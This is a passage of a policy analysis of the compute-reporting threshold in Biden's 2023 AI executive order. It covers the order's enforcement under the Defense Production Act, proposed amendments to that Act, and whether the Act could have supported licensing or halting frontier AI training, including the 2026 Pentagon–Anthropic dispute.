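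In 2023 and 2024, the situation may have been closest to the top row. Anderljung and colleagues saw no sign of severely dangerous capabilities in the models then in use, and a year later NTIA could not show that open weights did more harm than good. If these judgments were correct, the country lost little by waiting then. But the order was also meant for the next generation of models. The other two rows are more relevant to those models, and the case for waiting on them depends on the second stage. Neither report proposed an immediate licensing rule, and NTIA's appeared only 174 days before Trump revoked the order. When Biden signed the order in October 2023, Congress was divided and a presidential election was a year away, so a defender who put the chance of a second stage above five in eight at that time was being optimistic.

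## Compute figures: which developers the threshold reached

The number of developers covered by the reporting duty depended on how soon they would train general-purpose models above the threshold of 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. These operations are the calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that chips perform during training.

### How to count operations

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the total. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four more to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters,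 on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is 38 percent of the threshold and matches the figure from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the computation used to train leading models. A company could have halved its total by counting each multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. A rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have prevented this by counting them as two.

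The other method starts from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, can in theory perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 40 percent of the theoretical speed is a reasonable assumption. For 25,000 chips, the calculation is:

25,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second

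10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^18) ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or about 117 days

If each chip rents for $2 an hour (an illustrative price), the run costs about $140 million.

When a company publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI often infers the computation from the model's benchmark scores. It checked this approach on models whose computation it already knew, and the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate of 7 × 10^25 therefore can't show that a model stayed below the threshold.

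The inference works because models trained with more computation generally score higher. The order used computation as a stand-in for capability for the same reason. Developers also know roughly how much computation a training run will use, because they have to reserve the chips, so they can report the run before it begins.

### The thresholds for biology and for clusters

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Twenty-five H100s could reach it in the same 117 days for about $140,000. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, announced that it had trained ESM3, a 98-billion-parameter protein model, with about 10^24 operations. So at least one developer passed the biological threshold while the order was in force. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

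The number of H100s needed to reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second depends on which of the chip's speeds one uses. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern. Developers seldom train large models with sparse calculations.

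| How one counts an H100's speed | Operations per second | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit without sparsity, or 16-bit with it | 2.0 × 10^15 | about 51,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | about 25,000 |

BIS later proposed to exclude sparsity, which leaves a threshold of about 50,000 or 100,000 chips. Either number is far above the 25,000 chips that could train a reportable model in four months. A developer that hid such a training run could therefore have used a cluster too small to report, so the cluster reports were a poor check on the model reports.

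### Which models passed 10^26

Paul Scharre, who attended a briefing before the order's release, told Henshall that an administration official said the government had set the threshold above existing models but expected it to cover the next generation. Henshall also reported that the computation used to train leading models had been doubling every six months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold. On that trend, a model above the 10^26 threshold should have appeared around May 2024, but the first one in Epoch AI's data came out in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order.

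The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest models. For Grok 4, it uses the Epoch AI figure quoted by the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
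| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| *Trump revokes the order* | | *January 2025* | | |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500% |

Some of these figures are weak. Epoch AI calls its number for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 could also have passed the threshold, because if its estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI has better evidence for Grok-3, and that estimate is so far above the threshold that a moderate error would not put the true figure below it.

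In September 2024, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. That count could include companies that owned a large cluster but trained no large model, because BIS counted models and clusters together. BIS also wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI's April 2024 catalog of large models.

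At least one general-purpose developer, xAI, almost certainly had a reportable training run during the order's last months, and OpenAI may have had one too. The reporting duty also covered planned models, and BIS proposed to ask for plans six months ahead. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s (the number usually given for xAI's cluster) would have needed about 135 days to train Grok-3. To release it in February 2025, xAI would have had to start by mid-October 2024, and it would have passed 10^26 operations about a month later. xAI had not joined the voluntary commitments of July 2023, so the order applied to a developer that those commitments did not cover.

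Whether the same cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches the cluster threshold depends on the number format used to count operations. Its capacity is 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, just below the threshold, and almost twice the threshold with 8-bit numbers.

### Too high, or too low

Some early readers of the order thought 10^26 was much too high for a duty only to report. Others thought a lower threshold would have provoked more resistance from the industry. According to Epoch AI's data, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered models from seven American companies before the revocation: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act, as Kumar and Manning note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). A threshold of 10^23 would have covered far more models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127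 models worldwide known to exceed that level by October 2024, and 94 more that probably did.

A threshold of 10^25 looks like the better choice for gathering information. Seven companies is a manageable number, and all could afford to write reports. Officials would have received test results on models that people were already using, and could have learned to read such results before more capable models arrived, whereas the 10^26 threshold meant they had to wait for those models.

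Critics of regulation feared instead that the duty would spread to developers who posed little danger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that computing thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. Almost no model had passed the threshold when Omaar wrote, but the number was likely to grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

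But these are counts of models, and a few rich companies could train most of them. Computation would have to become a hundred times cheaper before a small firm could train a model of that size for $1.4 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also have raised the threshold well before then, since the order let her set the technical conditions. The complaint about small developers applies more strongly to the biological threshold, which a university laboratory could have exceeded on an ordinary research grant.

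### Capable models below the threshold

Developers have since found ways to improve models without a larger training run. Until 2024, most of the computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then began to use much more computation for reinforcement learning, which rewards a pretrained model for solving problems correctly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On an index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

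A larger pretraining run could bring a smaller gain than this. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137 on the index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the computation of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 pretraining operations to continue that pattern, but OpenAI did not follow it.

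The wording of the threshold determined whether computation used for reinforcement learning counted towards 10^26. Biden's interim threshold applied to the total computation used to train a model, which seems to include every stage. BIS included reinforcement learning in its proposed definition of training, but applied the threshold to a "training run". A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and the same number for reinforcement learning could have argued that these were separate runs, both below the threshold. Neither version clearly counted the computation used to generate artificial training data or the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer questions.

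The clearest evidence that frontier models can stay below the threshold comes from Anthropic. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, these totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more, and suggested 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5. Nesov had previously guessed a similar figure for the smaller Opus 4 models, but lowered it after McCandlish's statement. Outsiders may therefore have overestimated how many recent models exceed 10^26, and Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 deserves particular caution.

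Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further and argued that a developer could remain at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run. Algorithms had improved so quickly that total computation had become a poor guide to what a model could do. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic had been asking since June 2026 for large developers' legal duties to begin at 10^25 operations. Kaushik had feared that companies would stay below the threshold to avoid reporting. By 2026 they also had a commercial reason to do so, since a smaller model is cheaper to train and run.

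The order allowed the Secretary to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, but finding a better measure than computation is harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss the gains that separate o3 from GPT-4o. He wanted to add tests of the finished model, but a developer that must report its plans has no finished model to test yet.

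## What the law provided against a company that did not report

One of xAI's training runs almost certainly passed the reporting threshold in late 2024. Biden's order set no penalty for a developer that did not report such a run, and it could not have created one, because only Congress can make something a federal crime. But Congress had already attached a penalty to the DPA, the statute Biden relied on, so developers that ignored the reporting duty took a legal risk. The financial risk was small, though, and the government had to overcome several obstacles before it could punish anyone.

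### What officials could demand

Besides requiring reports, officials could use section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) to inspect a company's records and premises and to question people under oath. For example, an official could visit a frontier developer's data center to check the security measures the company had described. A government lawyer could ask an engineer under oath whether the company had ever tested how well its model helps with pathogens.

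Officials had a way to find a test result that a developer had left out of its report. But they could collect only existing information, because section 705 contains no power to make a developer run a test.

If a company disobeyed a subpoena, the government could ask a federal district court to order it to produce the documents or testify. The court could punish a company that disobeyed the order for contempt. Section 706 also lets the president ask a court to enforce any provision of the Act, even if he has not issued a subpoena. The administration official who told MacCarthy that the Justice Department was prepared to go to court probably had this section in mind.

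### How large the penalty was

Anyone who willfully fails to do what section 705 requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both.

The $10,000 fine is small compared with the cost of training. A $140 million training run on 25,000 rented chips costs $50,000 an hour, so the fine would pay for 12 minutes of it. The fine may even have been lower than the cost of writing the reports. When BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register in September 2024, it estimated that the covered companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. If 15 companies split those hours equally and an hour of staff time cost $100 (an illustrative figure), each would spend about $33,000 a year.

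A court could probably have imposed a fine larger than $10,000. A general federal statute on fines, 18 U.S.C. 3571, allows up to $200,000 against an organization for a misdemeanor of this grade unless the law that defines the offense exempts it, and section 705 does not. Even $200,000 would pay for only four hours of the same training run.

The prison term is a more serious threat because it falls on people. An executive who could ignore a $10,000 fine would take a criminal trial seriously, even if few first offenders get the maximum sentence for a misdemeanor. Several of the largest developers also sold cloud services to the government, which gave them commercial reasons not to defy it.

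Contempt could have cost a company far more than the fine. Section 705 sets no limit on the punishment for contempt, and judges often impose fines that grow every day until the party obeys. At $1 million a day (again illustrative), one day of disobedience would cost as much as a hundred of the fines in section 705. But a company would face this only if it defied a judge as well as an agency, and few are willing to do that. Taking a company to court would therefore mainly have gotten the report filed, though some weeks or months late.

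Congress, not Biden, set the low fine. Section 103 of the Act sets the same maximum fine and prison term for a company that refuses to put a defense contract ahead of its other work under Title I. Only Congress could have raised these maximums for AI developers.

### What the government needed before it could punish anyone

Biden addressed his order to the Secretary of Commerce, so developers had no duty to report until her department required information from them. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. A developer that BIS had overlooked could stay silent without violating section 705. The rule that BIS proposed in September would have closed this gap by requiring every developer above the threshold to report without being asked, but the proposal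 was not binding.

Prosecutors would then have had to prove that the refusal was willful, which in federal criminal law usually means that the defendant knew its conduct was unlawful. The order's loose wording would have helped the defense, because a developer could say it had honestly misread the past tense in the threshold or the gaps in the interim list of tests. The company might well lose a civil case and have to file the report, but a jury could easily doubt that it had meant to break the law.

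BIS also had no power under section 705 to impose the fine itself; the Justice Department had to prosecute and a court had to convict. The company would surely have argued that the DPA did not cover AI safety reports, and if a court had agreed, the government could have lost the power to require them from any developer. An administration that was already getting most of the reports it wanted would have had good reason not to take that risk over one missing report.

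The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 also bars the government from penalizing anyone for ignoring a federal request for information unless the request displays a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews such requests. If the number had been missing or expired, a company would have had a complete defense, even if it had refused willfully.

BIS planned to collect the reports under an existing OMB control number, 0694-0119, which covers its surveys of industries important to national security, so that it would not need a new approval. But the surveys BIS described under that number mostly ask about matters such as employment, supply chains, production and finances, with a few extra questions for particular industries. A developer could have argued that quarterly reports on biological-weapons tests were a different kind of collection and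 needed their own approval. BIS thought the existing number covered them, and that the added work did not require a change to its overall estimate of the burden on companies.

The Act also protected companies that complied. Under section 707, nobody can be held liable for damages or penalties that result from obeying a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later finds that rule or order invalid. A developer could cite this protection if a business partner sued it for handing over shared secrets. The protection also gave developers less reason to refuse a demand whose legality was in doubt.

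### Who could see the reports

Under section 705(d), a company could ask officials to keep its report secret, and only the president could override the request, on grounds of national defense. BIS promised in its proposed rule to treat everything developers submitted as confidential, whether or not they asked.

A developer that willfully refuses to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An official who willfully leaks protected information faces the same maximum penalty.

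There were good reasons to keep the reports secret. They would have contained training plans that competitors wanted, along with the locations of computing clusters and the measures protecting model weights, which could have helped a thief. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Developers would also have written more guarded answers if they had expected rivals to read them.

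But secrecy also removed the kind of public pressure that had led IBM to update its computer vision systems. Customers, investors and journalists would not learn of an alarming result from the government. Developers could still publish their own results, and some did publish safety tests, but they chose what to include.

The president's power to lift confidentiality is the closest thing in section 705 to a consequence for a bad result. He could have decided that national defense required a public warning about a model, and a developer might have delayed a release to avoid one. But he would have had to make that decision about specific information, and a detailed warning about a weapons risk could help an attacker.

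The confidentiality rule probably gave less protection to a company that refused to report, because the rule covers information "obtained under this section" and such a company would have provided none. Officials could therefore have publicly named a company that ignored the survey, and the bad publicity might have worried it more than the fine.

### Silence and bad news

The next table shows what the government could have done under the DPA's information and enforcement provisions, assuming it had made a valid demand.

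| What the developer does | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| Ignores the demand | Ask a court to order an answer, and prosecute if the refusal was willful |
| Leaves out a test result it was asked for | The same, if officials find out |
| Reports truthfully that it has run no tests | Nothing |
| Reports that it protects its weights badly | Nothing |
| Reports that its model helps novices make a pathogen, then releases it | Nothing |

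A developer that wanted to hide a result would have faced more legal risk by filing a false report than by refusing to report. A separate federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give an agency materially false information, punishable by up to five years in prison.

The last three rows support the critics' main complaint. Section 705 protects the government's access to information, and a developer that answers fully has met all its requirements, even if the answer is alarming. Making the penalty a thousand times larger would have changed only the first two rows.

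Congress had a reason not to simply add a penalty for bad test results. Testing was optional, so the penalty would have fallen only on developers that had looked for dangers, and the easiest way to avoid it would have been to stop looking. To make a penalty work in the last row, Congress would have had to require the tests and forbid the release of models that failed them, which is a licensing system or something close to it.

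### Whether anyone refused

The public evidence on compliance comes mostly from BIS. In its September 2024 notice, the bureau wrote that it had collected information through the January survey. It mentioned no refusals or prosecutions, but it did not say how many companies received the survey or how many answered. It distinguished companies that had "already submitted complete information" from others that would have to report under the new rule. Some companies may therefore have given incomplete answers, though the second group could consist entirely of companies that BIS had not surveyed.

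The notice is therefore weak evidence that the penalty worked. A developer may have answered because it feared prosecution, because it wanted good relations with the government, or because it had already promised in July 2023 to share information on risks. A prosecution would normally have left a public court record, but there would be no such record if a company objected to some of the questions and settled the matter with BIS by phone.

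Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not automatically excuse earlier refusals to report. Under section 706, an offense committed while a rule or order made under the Act was in force can still be prosecuted after that rule or order ends. Most federal crimes have a five-year limit, so prosecutors could in principle charge a company until early 2029 for ignoring a demand in early 2024. However, an administration that had abolished the reporting duty would have little apparent reason to bring such a case.

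### The bill to change section 705

In February 2026, Representative Warren Davidson and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to renew and revise the DPA. As reported by committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise the maximum fine for refusing to supply information from $10,000 to $100,000 and leave the prison term at one year. It would raise the fine for leaking confidential information by the same amount.

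For a frontier developer, the higher fine would pay for two hours of the $140 million training run, up from 12 minutes. The change may be smaller in practice, because the general statute on fines already seems to allow fines of $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization.

The bill would also narrow the president's power to demand information. At present he may demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to carry out the Act. The bill would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion", and would require information for studies of industry to be "essential" to them. A future president who wanted reports like those in Biden's order would have to show that he needed each item, rather than rely on his own discretion. That could be difficult for the results of a self-replication test, which are only indirectly connected to the supply of military goods.

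The bill would also forbid using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines to include anything whose disclosure could cause a person substantial embarrassment or inconvenience. Officials could still ask how a developer protects its weights, but they might not be able to ask for background checks of the employees who can copy them. A company challenging a demand would have to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so it could not choose a more favorable court, though it might get a final answer sooner. Together, these changes would have made a reporting duty like Biden's easier to contest and only slightly more costly to ignore.

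The House Financial Services Committee backed the bill 41 to 0 and reported it to the full House on 15 April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Senate had no companion bill as of 13 August. A House Rules Committee document (2026) shows that in June drafters had also prepared the text as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The bill would extend it for five years, but Congress took up a stopgap first. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date to 11 December. Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, reports that the stopgap became law in early September and extended two other programs in the same part of the draft until 11 December. If the final law also kept the DPA clause,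 most of the Act will expire on that date unless Congress acts again.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. It let the Act lapse in October and November 2025. A lapse might not immediately end the power to demand information, because section 705 grants it while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter".

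## Whether the Defense Production Act could have supported approval or a halt

Biden used the DPA only to collect information, and lawyers disputed whether the Act allowed even that. A president who wanted to require approval for training runs, or to stop one, would have needed much broader authority under the same Act.

### The legal basis for the reports

Under section 705, the president may collect information to administer the Act and to study whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS relied on the second purpose when it proposed its reporting rule in September 2024. It explained that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were building AI models into their products. If a model behaved unpredictably, or a foreign power tampered with it, those products might fail. The government therefore needed to know which companies could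 supply such models and how safe and reliable the models were.

This theory explains some of the order's questions better than others. A defense ministry that buys AI has an interest in how developers protect their weights. But a chatbot's ability to help a novice make a pathogen has little to do with how well it would work in a radar system. To justify asking about pathogens, the government could better rely on homeland security, which is part of the Act's definition of "national defense" and covers efforts to prevent terrorist attacks within the United States. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a November 2023 law firm note, pointed to emergency preparedness as another possible basis, which includes measures that protect civilians from hazards. The firm left open whether the required disclosures fell within the definition.

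The most detailed case against the reporting duty was Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra argued that Biden had stretched the meaning of "national defense" too far. Section 705 gives the president discretion, but only for the Act's own purposes, which Mehra took to be the supply of critical goods and services. Past presidents had mostly used the Act to deal with shortages or expand production, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra also thought the reports seemed intended to inform future regulation. That is a fair description, and the order's defenders had praised it for the same reason. Gathering information before making rules was good policy, but it was hard to justify under the DPA because Congress did not pass the Act to help the government prepare AI regulation.

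Mehra's argument has two weaknesses. The harms that Mehra called too vague, such as discrimination and job displacement, come from the order's opening sections, but the tests in section 4.2(a) concerned biological weapons, software exploits and similar dangers, which are much closer to national defense. Mehra's reading is also so narrow that it would rule out Trump's 2020 order on meat plants and Biden's 2022 order on baby formula.

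Mehra would have accepted a different order, aimed at specific foreign threats and with a clear "nexus" to defense needs. Mehra's examples included requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks. That would have gone further than Biden's order, which did not require any tests. Mehra did not explain which words in the Act would let a president impose such a requirement.

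Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Army and the Air Force, told Henshall that using the DPA to require disclosure was already "very aggressive" and that developers could challenge it in court. He did not expect them to, because almost all of them were already working with the government on AI safety. No developer is known to have sued, so the courts never decided whether the reporting duty was lawful.

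### What Title I might add

Section 101(a) of the Act, the core of Title I, lets the president make a company accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of other contracts. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities, in such amounts and "upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defense requires.

Samuel Hammond, who had welcomed the compute threshold, believed the government would intervene if a developer reported a dangerous model. He told Henshall that the government might block the model's release or even order the company to delete it. He thought the government could use the DPA to stop production as well as to require it.

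Hammond did not name a section, but the allocation clause is the obvious candidate. The Act defines "services" to include the development, distribution and use of a "critical technology item", and the president decides which technologies are critical. If he designated frontier AI as critical, offering a model to customers would arguably be a service that he could allocate. He might allocate none of that service to the public, or allocate it only if the model first passed a test. Officials who rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War also limited what civilian factories could make.

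Blanchard replied that action against the developer of an unsafe model "would be a stretch" and might well bring a lawsuit. The Act's text supports him, because to allocate something is to decide who gets it. Korean War officials withheld metal from civilian factories so that arms makers could have it, but withholding a dangerous model from everyone would not benefit the defense industry.

Section 101(b) is a further obstacle. The president may not use these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing real hardship in that market. A president who wanted to stop a model would consider it dangerous rather than essential, and software is hardly scarce when anyone with the weights can copy it.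 Although section 101(b) mentions only materials, the Act defines "materials" to include products, along with technical information and services connected with their use. That definition weakens the argument that access to a model is a service and so falls outside the restriction.

The history of the Act also supports Blanchard. When Congress wanted the president to be able to block a foreign purchase of an American company, it wrote that power explicitly into Title VII. The closest thing to a power to take a model from its developer would have been the requisition power, which Congress let lapse in 1953 and later repealed. Nothing in the allocation clause resembles a power to make a company destroy its own product, so Hammond's suggestion that the government could require deletion is weaker than his suggestion that it could prevent a release.

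Chips fit Title I much better than models do. They are physical goods, they were scarce in 2023, and the defense industry needs them. A president could have found that AI chips met the test in section 101(b) and directed some of them to defense work. If the government had reserved a cluster of 100,000 H100s for the 135 days it takes to train a model like Grok-3, the developer would have had to wait or find other chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the reservation would have cost $648 million. The government would also have needed a genuine defense use for the chips, since a judge would be unlikely to allow the reservation if he or she thought the defense work was a pretext for stopping the training run.

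Section 102, which forbids hoarding, would have been less useful. It applies to people who accumulate designated scarce materials beyond the reasonable demands of their business, and a developer that runs its chips continuously is not doing that.

The Act does offer a lawful route to a voluntary halt. Under section 708, a president who finds a possible direct threat to the national defense can bring companies together to make voluntary agreements. Participants get some protection from antitrust law, which might otherwise prohibit competitors from agreeing to delay their products. Developers could perhaps have used such an agreement to hold back their most capable models until someone had tested them, but the president could not have forced a developer to join.

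### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, a later administration threatened to use the DPA against a frontier developer for nearly the opposite purpose. Anthropic did not want the military to use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

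The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) analyzed the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I, and argued that the strength of the government's case depended on what it demanded. The power to put defense contracts first is well established, and officials already use it for software. If the Pentagon had only wanted its requests to Claude answered before those of other customers, it would have had a strong case.

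The Pentagon more likely wanted Claude without the usage limits in Anthropic's contract. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, citing the words "upon such conditions". Anthropic could argue that its limits were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, said neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favored the government.

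A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, has argued that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily supply. Some federal agencies read the Act more broadly, as allowing such orders. Commerce Department regulations partly support Baker. They normally let a company refuse a priority order for "an item not supplied", but the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein added that forced retraining would raise an unsettled First Amendment question, because a company might argue that its training choices are expression.

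A president could use the same words to add safeguards. The table applies Rozenshtein's analysis to similar orders that Biden might have given.

| What the Pentagon might demand | A similar order for safety | Support in Title I |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the military before other customers | Let government testers use a model before other customers | Strong if the model is on sale, doubtful if it is unreleased |
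| Supply Claude without the contract's limits on use | Supply a model only to customers who accept limits on use | Disputed |
| Retrain Claude to remove safeguards | Retrain a model to add safeguards | Weak |

The priority contract in the top row was probably the best step beyond reporting that Title I offered Biden. It might have given the Commerce Department a right to test models before release, which section 4.2(a) did not provide. A developer could have objected that it did not yet supply the model to anyone, but the department could have overridden that objection. The government would have gained its own test results but still had no power to stop the release.

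The table has no row for pre-approval or a halt because the Pentagon wanted more from Anthropic, while those measures would require a company to produce less. Even if Hegseth had won completely, it would not have settled whether a president can use Title I to stop a model.

Hegseth did not get a ruling on Title I. After talks broke down, the Pentagon used a different statute to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*). A court temporarily blocked the label in March (Semafor, *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (Fortune, 2026). On 3 September, the Pentagon maintained that the label still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic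 remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

Lin also saw a contradiction in the government's position, MeriTalk reports. Days before the government called Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had proposed using the DPA, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. A president who used the allocation clause to stop a dangerous model could face a similar objection, since section 101(b) might require him to declare the model essential first.

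Baker has observed that the government can sometimes get what it wants just by having a power it might use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives mixed evidence. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but Anthropic refused despite the threat. Biden might have persuaded some developers to delay a model by hinting that he would use Title I, but he could not have relied on such hints with a company willing to go to court.

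### How the courts would have treated an approval order

Suppose that in October 2023 Biden had cited the DPA and ordered that no company could begin a training run above 10^26 operations until the Secretary of Commerce approved it. A developer would have had strong reason to sue, because a refusal could have stopped it from building its next product, whereas a reporting duty takes only some staff time. Bullock expected a company facing a Title I order to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it, which a judge can do within days. A court might have blocked the approval order long before any model reached the threshold.

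The judge would probably have begun with *Youngstown*, the 1952 case on Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Courts often use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which says that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he goes against its wishes. Truman had little support from Congress, which in 1947 had considered and rejected seizure as a way to deal with strikes. His lawyers also conceded that he had not met the conditions of the statutes, including the DPA, that did let him take property.

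Biden would have argued that Congress had authorized his order through the allocation clause. If the judge disagreed, Biden would have had to rely on his own constitutional powers, and his position would have been weaker than Truman's. Truman lost even though he was fighting a war that needed steel, while Biden would have been acting in peacetime against models that nobody had trained yet. Biden could have pointed out that Congress had never rejected AI licensing, but Congress had removed the power to requisition property from the DPA.

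His reading of the allocation clause would then have run into the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act to move the country's power supply away from coal. Mehra thought courts might also apply it to Biden's reporting duty. Such a challenge seems unlikely to have succeeded, because BIS estimated that the duty would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which would cost about $500,000 at $100 an hour.

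An approval order would have been much more vulnerable. Mehra puts the AI market's revenue at more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order, and the Secretary would have controlled which new frontier models could enter that market. She would have based this power on a 1950 clause that does not mention licenses and that presidents have hardly used since the Korean War. The government's best answer is that the DPA, unlike many statutes, explicitly gives the president power to direct parts of the economy. Rozenshtein accepts this. But pre-approval is a long way from priority access to existing products, and he thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from such access.

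The government might also have argued that the doctrine applies less strictly to national security. Mehra notes that courts give the president more freedom when Congress has added to powers he already has, as in foreign affairs. This argument could help defend an order meant to keep Chinese spies from stealing model weights, but it would do less for a rule on whether an American company may train a model in the United States and sell it to Americans.

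The government would also have lost a possible defense of an approval rule in June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute it administered. *Loper Bright* required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive. Biden had signed his order eight months earlier, but an approval rule would probably still have been in litigation.

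Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an official discretion by statute, and the Act's phrase "as he shall deem necessary or appropriate" does that. A judge might therefore defer to the president on whether the national defense requires an allocation. But the judge would decide independently whether refusing permission to train a model is an "allocation." The approval order depends on that question, which the government would probably have lost.

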